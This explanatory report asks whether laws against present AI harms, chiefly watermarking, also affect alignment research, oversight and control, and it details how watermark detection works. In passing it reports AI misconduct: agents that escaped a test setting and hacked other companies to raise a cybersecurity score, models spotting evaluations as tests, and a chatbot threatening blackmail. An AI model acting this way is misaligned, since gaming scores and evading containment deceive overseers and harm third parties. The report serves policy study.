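# Which measures against present AI harms also reduce the risk of misaligned AI, and which work against it

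## Present harms, misalignment and why one measure can affect both

A present-harm measure is a law, rule or technique that a government or company adopts to reduce a harm AI already causes, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes, the unpaid use of creative work or higher power bills. Misalignment is a separate problem, in which an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. A watermarking rule, for example, may make research on misalignment easier or harder even if the legislators who voted for it did not have misalignment in mind, because it can affect the same companies, models, data and computers that the researchers need.

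### What misalignment is

Developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a model will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the developer rewards something that only stands in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

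A chatbot with this kind of fault produces bad text. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them, which nobody had intended, but it did not act on the threat. An AI agent can do more than produce text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses the term for a system that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and changes its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. If an agent pursues the wrong aim, it may do damage before anyone checks its work.

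In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet cause a real loss of control, because they failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Later events cast some doubt on that judgement. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their sealed test setting, got online and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This looks like goal misspecification, since the score was meant to measure skill but the agents could also raise it by breaking into other systems. In September the sponsors of three state AI laws called such behaviour "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*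 (2026). In October Anthropic reported unintended actions by its model Claude on real websites.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and none of these incidents meets that definition. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

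### What a measure can affect

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue intended aims and checking whether they do. It needs people, capable models to study, data whose contents researchers know, and computing power (compute) to train and run models. A measure that increases or reduces any of these affects alignment research, even if its text never mentions alignment.

Oversight capacity is the ability of developers, outside testers and governments to see what AI systems do and to find problems in time. It is already strained. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, so a dangerous trait can go unnoticed until after release. Developers also use AI to oversee AI, including in safety testing, and Casper and Mindermann warn that human staff may struggle to verify this oversight.

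Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Control of them is the practical and legal ability to restrict, correct, withdraw or halt such a system or its development. A regulator can have oversight without control if it can see a fault but has no power to order a withdrawal. Open-weight models are hard to control because anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

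Pace, or how fast frontier systems become more capable, needs separate treatment because people who agree about the danger disagree about whether slower progress would be safer.

The main argument for slowing down is that it would allow time to finish alignment research and for society to prepare. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also lists competition as a risk in itself because racing makes unsafe releases more likely.

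The main objection to a slowdown is that it may not apply to every developer. The letter's signatories accept that no laboratory can slow down alone. The US Treasury's answer, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A rule that slows only the more careful developers could let less careful ones take the lead.

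A second doubt is whether alignment research can get much further without more advanced models to work on. One reply to the essay *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* concedes that it may not, but points out that hardly anyone has tried theoretical work, and that governments could lift a pause if that work stopped making progress. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for being able to slow development, but accepts that the trade-offs could make particular ways of doing so a bad idea.

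"Slower" can also mean less than it seems to. In a comment reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a signatory of the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. So a measure that slows AI development doesn't necessarily improve safety. Its effect depends on whom it slows and what safety researchers lose as a result.

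### The four main measures

Watermarking and provenance rules are a response to people who pass off AI output as genuine, often to defraud or impersonate someone. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal in the output that software can recognise. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how someone made the file and with what tool. The rules apply mainly to companies that supply generative tools. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires them to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form.

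Copyright limits address the training of models on books, journalism, music and pictures without permission or payment, and they apply to those who gather the data and those who train on it. In the European Union, rights holders can opt their works out of commercial data mining. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting that choice and must publish a summary of their training content.

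Energy limits address higher electricity bills, strained grids and the local effects of data centres. They apply to the centres' operators and the utilities that supply them, regardless of what the computers are used for. Some pause new construction, and others make operators pay for grid upgrades or cut consumption when power runs short.

Deepfake bans target fake images, video and audio of real people, above all sexual images made without consent. Casper and Mindermann report that this abuse has greatly increased as open models have let more people make video deepfakes and some commercial providers have lacked effective safeguards. Many bans apply to the person who publishes the image and the platform that hosts it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes publication a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. Some versions also apply to the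 makers of the tools.

### How the question arose

The suspicion that work on present harms and work on misalignment hinder each other predates most of these rules. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered whether the two compete for media attention, funding or talent. Krakovna saw "two growing pies" of money with little overlap, because donors to research on advanced AI would probably not have funded anything else, and thought the field was too small to drain talent from elsewhere. Krakovna also thought media coverage of superintelligence had done more harm than good, and would happily have given all the airtime to current problems. Some research served both causes, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

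This was an informal judgement about a very small field. Krakovna's list also leaves out compute, training data and legislators' time, which the measures above affect.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, moved the discussion from research to policy. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such agreements are useful when the dispute will not end soon and the problem is urgent. For example, a person worried about election fraud and a person worried about superintelligence could both support rules against AI disinformation.

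Stix and Maas acknowledge two drawbacks. Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, because the parties haven't worked out its limits. They can also settle on a phrase like "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything, so Stix and Maas advise tying the agreement to concrete policies. For someone drafting a bill, that means getting agreement on specific clauses.

Present harms and misalignment are also linked through AI's effects on society. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI already in use can raise the odds of a catastrophe without directly causing it, mainly by shifting power between states, companies and citizens and by degrading the information people rely on to act together. Competition connects these effects to misalignment, since an arms race rewards developers for cutting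 corners on safety, and the habit could last until someone builds a far more capable system. The paper describes possible causes without estimating their size, so it gives only a reason to look for indirect effects.

The debate split into two camps, AI ethics, which is concerned with present harms, and AI safety, which is concerned with misalignment and catastrophe. Their subjects were often called "near-term" and "long-term". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed dropping those labels because many experts had come to expect the critical breakthrough within the decade.

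In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers to see what each camp studies, with a cut-off in July 2025. The ethics papers were the full proceedings of that field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other individual authors.

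They worked from titles and abstracts. They used text-mining software to get an initial overview of the topics, and from this they built a list of risks and remedies for each field. One of them then labelled every paper by hand with up to three categories, once using only the list for that paper's field and once using both lists. They counted an overlap when an ethics paper received a label from the safety list or a safety paper received one from the ethics list.

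Each field turned out to have concerns that the other hardly touches. Ethics papers covered climate inequity, workplace management by algorithm and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions. Safety papers covered self-improving agents, collusion between agents and tampering with the rewards that agents learn from. But seven kinds of risk appeared on both sides:

- poor interpretability
- badly specified systems
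- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- opaque training data
- shifts in data after training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often want the same thing for different reasons. Ethics researchers study where training data comes from out of concern for accountability and intellectual property. Safety researchers study the data to learn what a model can do, what it has memorised and how it generalises. A disclosure rule written to protect authors might therefore help people who study misalignment. Abstracts in the two fields have also become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may account for some of this.

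Shared topics are weaker evidence than shared interests. One person did the labelling, and the study deliberately left out cases where the two fields' goals might be incompatible, which are the cases a legislator most needs to know about. Shared topics also haven't led to much joint work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

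### Three starting positions

Some people expect measures against present harms to help, on the whole, with misalignment. Casper, who later co-led the writing of the Singapore Consensus, gives three reasons for working on present problems: they matter in themselves, working on them teaches lessons that apply to higher-stakes problems, and the work wins allies for AI safety. The lessons include legal precedent as well as technical tools. Laws against discriminatory AI or the misuse of image generators define harms and set up ways to seek redress, and Casper thinks they could grow into "filters and obstacles to the deployment of risky systems". Part of this argument depends on slower AI development being safer. Casper writes, "If auditing and slow timelines are good, so is this kind of bureaucracy."

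The technical case does not depend on that premise. Casper and Mindermann recommend filtering training data to remove both child abuse images and knowledge useful for weapons. They also want safeguards on open-weight models that still work after retraining, whatever the type of misuse. But these are research priorities, and some of the methods do not yet work reliably.

Others think the two problems are largely unrelated. Casper was replying to an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano titled *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) helps explain this view by distinguishing harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. A model that repeats misinformation from its training data is performing badly, and a developer can respond by making it more accurate. Greater accuracy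 doesn't help with a system that is dangerous because it is good at pursuing the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report* reflects a similar division. Its 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier. That may be a sensible way to divide up a report, but it doesn't settle how a copyright law affects the data used to train a frontier model.

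The remaining position is that the two compete. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that speculative catastrophes draw money, talent and attention away from people AI is already hurting. The strength of this argument depends partly on how likely the catastrophes are, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about them make other causes relatively more attractive. Häggström finds that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. But Christiano had a worry in the other direction. He feared that if companies used alignment techniques to make their products extremely inoffensive, frustrated users would turn against alignment itself.

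Häggström points out that interest in one AI risk can spill over to another, so the total amount of attention need not be fixed, and early experiments on public attention tentatively support this. The supply of compute is less flexible. If a power cap leaves a company with fewer working chips than it planned for, its managers have to choose between training the next model and running safety experiments.

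## How to judge whether a measure helps, hinders or makes no difference

To judge a measure, an analyst has to look at what developers and researchers do in response to it, as well as at its wording. For example, a company left short of chips by a power cap might delay its next model or drop its safety experiments, and an analyst can't tell which from the text of the cap.

### Differential technology development

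The closest published framework is differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Bostrom thought people would probably get around a ban on any technology with large commercial potential. It seemed more realistic to him to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that reduce the danger.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes three kinds of technology worth having early. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for power stations. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without modifying the risky technology, and substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a way to make it safe. On this view, a measure that slows alignment research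 and frontier development equally delays both powerful AI and the means of making it safe, without changing which comes first.

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) concludes that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg adds that foresight is best where effects are direct and worst for general-purpose technologies, so the effects of AI may be especially hard to foresee.

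Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that defensive technology is a clear enough category to use. In the original paper, Bostrom counted superintelligence as a technology worth promoting because it would help against dangerous nanotechnology. A missile shield could make the country behind it more willing to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call the same technology obviously defensive and obviously offensive. He accepts that the answer is often clear for technologies already in use, such as aircraft safety engineering. This favours narrow questions, such as whether a particular clause gives an investigator new information. An analyst can answer that, but there may be no usable answer to whether watermarking is good for humanity in the long run.

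The procedure for doing this has five steps.

### Step 1: State who is bound, what they must do and which systems it touches

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's primer for legislators. Journalists called both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 landmark AI legislation, although the first addresses bias in automated decisions and the second addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models. The primer sorts laws by the harm they address, the way they intervene and the actor they target, from chip makers to end users. This classification is a good start, but it leaves out copyright and the environmental impact of training.

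A measure's wording matters more than its title. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to frontier developers, but neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out by its agents, according to a 2026 report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

A law's effect also depends on whether it is in force. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free speech grounds, and a blocked law can affect AI systems only if companies act in anticipation of it.

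### Step 2: Trace the effect on each target and on pace

The three targets are alignment research, oversight capacity and control of frontier systems. For alignment research, the analyst asks who gains or loses staff, models, data or compute. For oversight, the analyst asks whether the measure lets anyone see something new about a system's behaviour early enough to act on it. Control improves only if someone gains the power or the practical means to restrict, correct, withdraw or halt a system. The effect on the pace of AI development depends on whether the measure reduces something that limits progress, and for which developers. The analyst records political effects separately, such as a law making the next one easier to pass.

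An apparent benefit can also backfire. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways this can happen to alignment work:

- It speeds up capabilities more than safeguards.
- It gives people a false sense of security.
- It makes a system safe enough for the developer to release but not safe enough for society.
- It makes a system more obedient to someone who wants to misuse it.

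They wrote for governments and foundations that fund alignment work, but the same problems can arise with laws. For example, a rule that made chatbots reliably polite could help a company sell an agent even if nobody had improved how it behaves on long tasks.

Measures can also affect safety and speed independently. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that some policies would reduce risk with little effect on innovation. The Institute for Progress proposes that, if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, companies should move compute and staff from it to safety research and to new uses of existing models. That would slow automated AI research and give alignment research more compute and staff.

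### Step 3: Ask what developers will do instead

How developers respond to a rule may matter more than the rule itself. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking whether every actor in a forecast has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If not, the forecast leaves out something an actor would do.

Sandberg's history of technology bans gives some idea of when substitution is easy. Bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop the technology and can do so cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. A 2006 US law on online gambling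 did better by stopping banks and card companies from processing the payments. By the same reasoning, a data centre should be much easier to restrict than a model file.

The prohibition of recreational drugs is a more worrying precedent. Production and use remained widespread despite decades of bans, while scientific research on the drugs fell drastically. Researchers usually work in the open and obey the law. A restriction on AI could likewise hinder the people who study a danger more than the people who create it.

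The effective cut is the share of a restricted input that developers really lose:

effective cut = coverage × size of the cut × (1 − share substituted)

Suppose a rule covers 80% of frontier developers and removes 50% of some input, such as training text, and the developers replace 70% of what they lose. The effective cut is 12% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). Another 28% of the input (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7) is replaced with something else, and the other 60% is unchanged.

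A newspaper would probably report this as a 50% cut, about four times the real loss. It would also leave out the larger effect, which is that developers have replaced more than twice as much of the input as they have lost. The change in method may therefore matter more than the loss. For example, copyright limits could push developers from human writing towards synthetic data (text produced by other models) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a model trained that way might behave differently.

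The share substituted is often the hardest figure to find, and the result depends heavily on it. The effective cut is 4% if developers replace 90% of the loss, but 24% if they replace 40%. The example also assumes that all developers use similar amounts of the input. If they don't, coverage should be the share of the input that covered developers use, because one very large company outside the rule can matter more than ten small ones inside it. A 12% cut in an input also doesn't mean 12% slower progress. For data centres, the delay has to be calculated separately.

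The same formula can be used to estimate the effect on safety researchers. Suppose the invented rule also covers every university laboratory, and the laboratories can replace only 20% of what they lose. Their effective cut is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, more than three times the developers' cut. Such a rule would harm outside alignment research more than frontier development.

### Step 4: Compare with what would have happened anyway

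A measure should be judged against what would have happened without it, not against what happened before it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are beginning to work as a national standard in the United States. If so, a third state that copies them will add little, even if its law is well written.

Developers also do some safety work for commercial reasons, because a model that does what its developer intends is a better product. Guest and colleagues warn that if public money funds alignment work that mainly makes models more useful, it may only replace money companies would have spent anyway. A law requiring such work could have little effect for the same reason.

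The baseline pace of AI development is disputed. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models started a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Analysts who start from different trends could reach different estimates of how much a rule slows development.

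### Step 5: Record sign, size and strength of evidence

Each measure has a separate entry for its effect on each target and on pace. An entry records whether the effect is positive, negative, absent or unknown, how large it is, and what kind of evidence supports it. The size can be rough. The evidence is "measured" if someone has compared what happened with and without the measure, or with more and less of it, and "argued" if it rests on a plausible mechanism.

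Numbers can make an argued effect look like a measured one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. Under "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10%. The study describes its figures as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies, and notes that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The drop from 18 to five is also the estimated effect of a whole set of mitigations, so a legislator can't infer from it what any one law would do.

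A test can show that a measure works as designed without showing that it reduces the risk of misaligned AI. If a hypothetical test found that software recognises 95% of watermarked images, that would be good evidence about detection, but the claim that detection helps anyone catch a misaligned agent would still rest on argument.

### A measure that makes almost no difference

Some laws try to prevent deception by requiring companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act puts this duty on the providers of systems that interact directly with people, unless the use of AI is already obvious.

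The duty applies to simple customer service bots and frontier chatbots alike. A provider can usually comply by adding a line of text, so it has little reason to look for a substitute. Nobody loses data, chips or access to a model. The leading chatbots are already sold as AI, so for frontier systems the law mostly requires what companies would have done anyway.

| | Sign | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
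| Alignment research | None | None | Argued: researchers keep the same data, models and compute |
| Oversight capacity | Positive | Very small | Argued: people who know they are dealing with an AI can report its faults as such |
| Control of frontier systems | None | None | Argued: a notice gives nobody the power to withdraw a system |
| Pace | None | None | Argued: the cost is trivial |

A measure makes "no difference" if an analyst has examined each way it could affect the risk of misaligned AI and found little or no effect. The term does not cover measures whose effects are unknown, or whose large benefit offsets a large harm. A duty that makes no difference to this risk may still be worth having if it prevents deception.

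A change in a measure's wording could change whether it helps. If legislators required AI agents to identify themselves and their operators to every website they used, investigators could trace what an agent had done, which could substantially improve oversight. But an agent that had escaped its developer's control might not comply.

### Common errors

People who think AI is advancing too fast can easily make the mistake of counting any burden on AI companies as a gain for safety, without explaining how it would make AI safer. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* comes close to this. It argues that more oversight of training data would help to slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research", but it doesn't estimate how much data companies would lose or what they would use instead. It makes a better argument when it says that such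 oversight may help prevent goal misspecification, which could make a system safer. It also matters who bears the burden. The Institute for Progress wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

Another error is to treat image tools as frontier systems, for example by using evidence about an app that generates fake nudes from photographs to draw conclusions about autonomous agents. Some companies make both image generators and frontier models, so a rule can apply to a frontier developer without affecting its most capable system.

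Estimates of 100% coverage often leave out open-weight models. So do clauses that rely on "the provider" to monitor or withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Institute for Law & AI uses open-weight models as an example of conflicting aims, because encouraging them may prevent a few companies from gaining too much power but makes it harder to enforce rules and restrict malicious users. Many outside researchers also depend on these models, so restricting them could improve control but set back alignment research.

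Combining a measure's effects on control and on alignment research into one overall score would also be a mistake. A measure with +2 for control and −2 for alignment research would score zero, the same as a measure that did nothing. Legislators must eventually weigh the effects against each other to vote yes or no, but if they can see them separately, they can first look for an amendment that removes the harmful one, such as an exemption for researchers.

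### Whether such judgements are too uncertain to guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. No past event is similar enough, and no theory reliable enough, to base such an estimate on, and a good record of forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

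Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting under the essay objects that if the estimates are so poor, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase the risk.

The five steps do not require an estimate of extinction risk. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% can agree that a rule takes data away from alignment researchers, and disagree only about how much that matters.

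A more radical objection is that effects nobody has thought of could outweigh all the known ones, so we can't know whether a measure helps or hinders overall. This objection is hard to answer for claims about the distant future. It is weaker for claims about how a rule will affect a laboratory's data or computers over the next two years, although even there "unknown" is sometimes the right entry. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different views repeat such assessments regularly.

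Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. The Institute for Progress, which takes the risk more seriously, similarly wants policies to cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risk turns out to be small. Measures against present harms meet these conditions more easily, because a law that reduces fraud is useful even if AI systems never become hard to control.

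## Watermarking and provenance: what they let overseers trace and what they do to model behaviour

Developers watermark text by altering how the model chooses its words. The watermark lets people trace the text later, but the alteration can also affect how truthful the model is and what it refuses to do. A notice that tells people they are talking to an AI doesn't carry this risk, because it doesn't change the model.

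### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, describe two main ways of adding a mark. The simpler one is KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023:

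1. The software combines the last few tokens with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The green share is γ (gamma), and the split changes as the text goes on.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token and then draws a token as usual.
4. Later, anyone who has the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens in a text. They don't need the model.

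The bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a 50% probability each, and only "large" is green. The bonus raises the probability of "large" to 88%. But if the model gives a red token, such as the name of a capital city, a probability of 99.9%, the bonus raises a green alternative only from 0.1% to 0.7%. So the watermark is stronger where the model has several likely words to choose from, and faint in passages full of facts and figures.

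The detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Someone writing without the key would hit about γT green tokens by chance, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then z ≈ 4.2, and an unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times.

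That is strong evidence about a single text, but a website that checked a million human texts of this length would still get about 11 false alarms. Shorter texts give much weaker evidence. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 35 would reach it. The formula also assumes that each token is an independent coin toss, which isn't true when phrases repeat, so a developer should check the false-alarm rate on real human writing.

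The other approach, the Gumbel watermark, uses the key to replace the random draw. The software adds key-based noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Averaged over all possible keys, every token comes up exactly as often as it would without the watermark, so researchers call this kind of scheme "distortion-free". But with any one key, the same prompt always produces the same answer.

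Google DeepMind has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic began marking the text of new Claude models in August 2026. Claude's mark comes from a secret key that influences the choice when Claude has several equally natural ways to continue a sentence. The mark has no hidden characters, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper.

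### Signed metadata and providers' logs

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file, and it doesn't alter the content. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, as a chain of custody for digital files. An intact signature is better evidence than a watermark because the check doesn't depend on a statistical threshold. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and there is nowhere in plain text to attach one. Anthropic therefore watermarks text and signs media files, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

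A provider can also keep a log of its model's outputs and compare a disputed text with it. Logging doesn't change the model's behaviour, and it works on short texts and computer code. A log can also show the prompt, the account and the actions an agent took, which would be far more useful to someone investigating a misaligned agent than a watermark detector's count of green tokens. But a log covers only models that the provider hosts, outsiders depend on the provider to search it, and keeping it raises privacy problems.

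### Linking a text to a model

Watermarks work well for linking a long, unedited text to the model that wrote it. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested five schemes on medical questions. They could generally make the marks strong enough to catch 99% of marked answers while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, also found that watermarks help providers recognise their models' outputs, although attacks made detection worse.

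In a statement quoted by the technology site Android Authority, Anthropic explains that its watermark key can only show how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it, since another company's model would use a different key. Even a correct positive result can mislead, because a press officer who asks Claude to translate or tidy up a human draft may get back a marked document. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the Act exempts text that an AI has only proofread.

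Watermarks are most likely to help trace text from people who don't try to remove them, because people who want to remove a mark often can. The AI researcher Raschka expects moderate to heavy editing, or rephrasing by a model without a watermark, to be enough, though the text may get worse. The evidence is mixed. Verma and colleagues cite one study in which both KGW and Gumbel marks remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing, and another that proves there are limits to how robust any watermark can be.

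Open-weight models are a bigger gap. The software that samples tokens adds the KGW and Gumbel marks, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the marks out. A fraudster who wants unmarked text can switch to such a model. In the effective-cut formula, this means coverage is well below 100% and substitution is easy.

### Keeping AI text out of training data

Developers train new models on text from the web, and AI writes a growing share of it. Verma and colleagues cite the worry that models trained on the output of earlier models will gradually lose diversity. If developers could filter out marked text, they could avoid some of that loss. The marks would also help alignment researchers judge whether a model learned a behaviour from people or from another model.

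This benefit has been argued for but not yet measured, and a simple calculation suggests it would be limited. If 60% of the AI text on the web has a watermark and a filter recognises 90% of that, the filter removes 54% of the AI text and leaves 46%. It also needs the key, or a detection service, from every provider. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would discard 10 million of every billion pages that people wrote, as well as human drafts that an AI had only polished. A developer might accept those losses, but this method is unlikely to produce a clean dataset.

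### Detecting distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation affects the pace of AI development by helping followers catch up with the leading developers. It also affects control, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

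Watermarks can help detect distillation because a student model picks up patterns in its teacher's output. *TextSeal* (2026), using a term from Sander and colleagues, calls a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on marked text inherits a detectable preference for certain tokens. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) formally defines a marked dataset as radioactive at level α if a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model never trained on it can give a p-value below α.

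*TextSeal* trained a small open student model, Qwen2.5-3B, on watermarked text from a teacher model and checked whether the student's predictions leaned towards the tokens that the watermark key favoured. All three watermarks tested passed to the student, and the strongest result had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The test uses the student's individual token predictions, which are easy to obtain if the student is open-weight.

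*Watermark Basins* (2026) studies the harder case, in which an investigator can only send the suspect model prompts and read its answers. The researchers trained groups of 50 student models on 1,900 examples each and varied the marked share from 1% to 100%. Their ability to detect the distillation depended mostly on this share. They flagged none of 50 students trained on clean data, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

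In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), models trained only on numerical scores from another model, not on its text, picked up a detectable mark in the form of their answers and in how they solved problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, but targeted attempts to remove it weakened it.

These results were measured in small experiments in which the researchers knew what the student models had been trained on. A company building a frontier system would mix the copied text with far more text from other sources, and it could rephrase the copied text first. If it copied from several watermarked models, their marks might interfere with each other. The method also can't settle past disputes about Claude, since Anthropic only started marking text in August. Proof of copying doesn't slow anyone down unless a provider closes accounts or a government imposes a penalty.

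### Identifying AI agents

If an AI agent damages someone's systems, investigators need to know whose agent it was. A text watermark is little help, because agents do much of their work by calling software tools. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most of the watermark's signal disappears when a model's decision turns into a short command such as "send_email". The OpenAI agents that escaped their test in July would probably have left commands and network requests behind, with little prose for a detector to check.

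Some researchers watermark an agent's actions. *AgentMark* (2026) separates planning, such as choosing which tool to use next, from how the agent carries out the plan. It puts the watermark in the planning choices, using a method designed to keep the overall probability of each choice the same so that the agent performs as well as before. An investigator with the key can look for the watermark in a record of the agent's actions.

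This is promising, but it is a weak form of identification. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) presents a defence against forged marks but reports that the defence does not stop some attacks that copy a genuine agent's behaviour. It describes watermarks as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure". An investigator who treated a forged mark as proof would blame the wrong company.

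Unlike a rule that tells agents to identify themselves, behavioural marks don't depend on the agent's cooperation when it runs on the provider's servers, because the provider's software adds them. This advantage disappears if the agent copies its own model to another computer and runs it there without that software.

### Why a mark says nothing about alignment

The formula for z uses the length of the text and the number of green tokens, but not what the text means or why the model wrote it. A detector would therefore give similar scores to text from an honest model and a deceptive one if both used the same key and had the same freedom in choosing words. Finding a watermark can help identify the model that wrote a text, but it doesn't show whether that model is safe.

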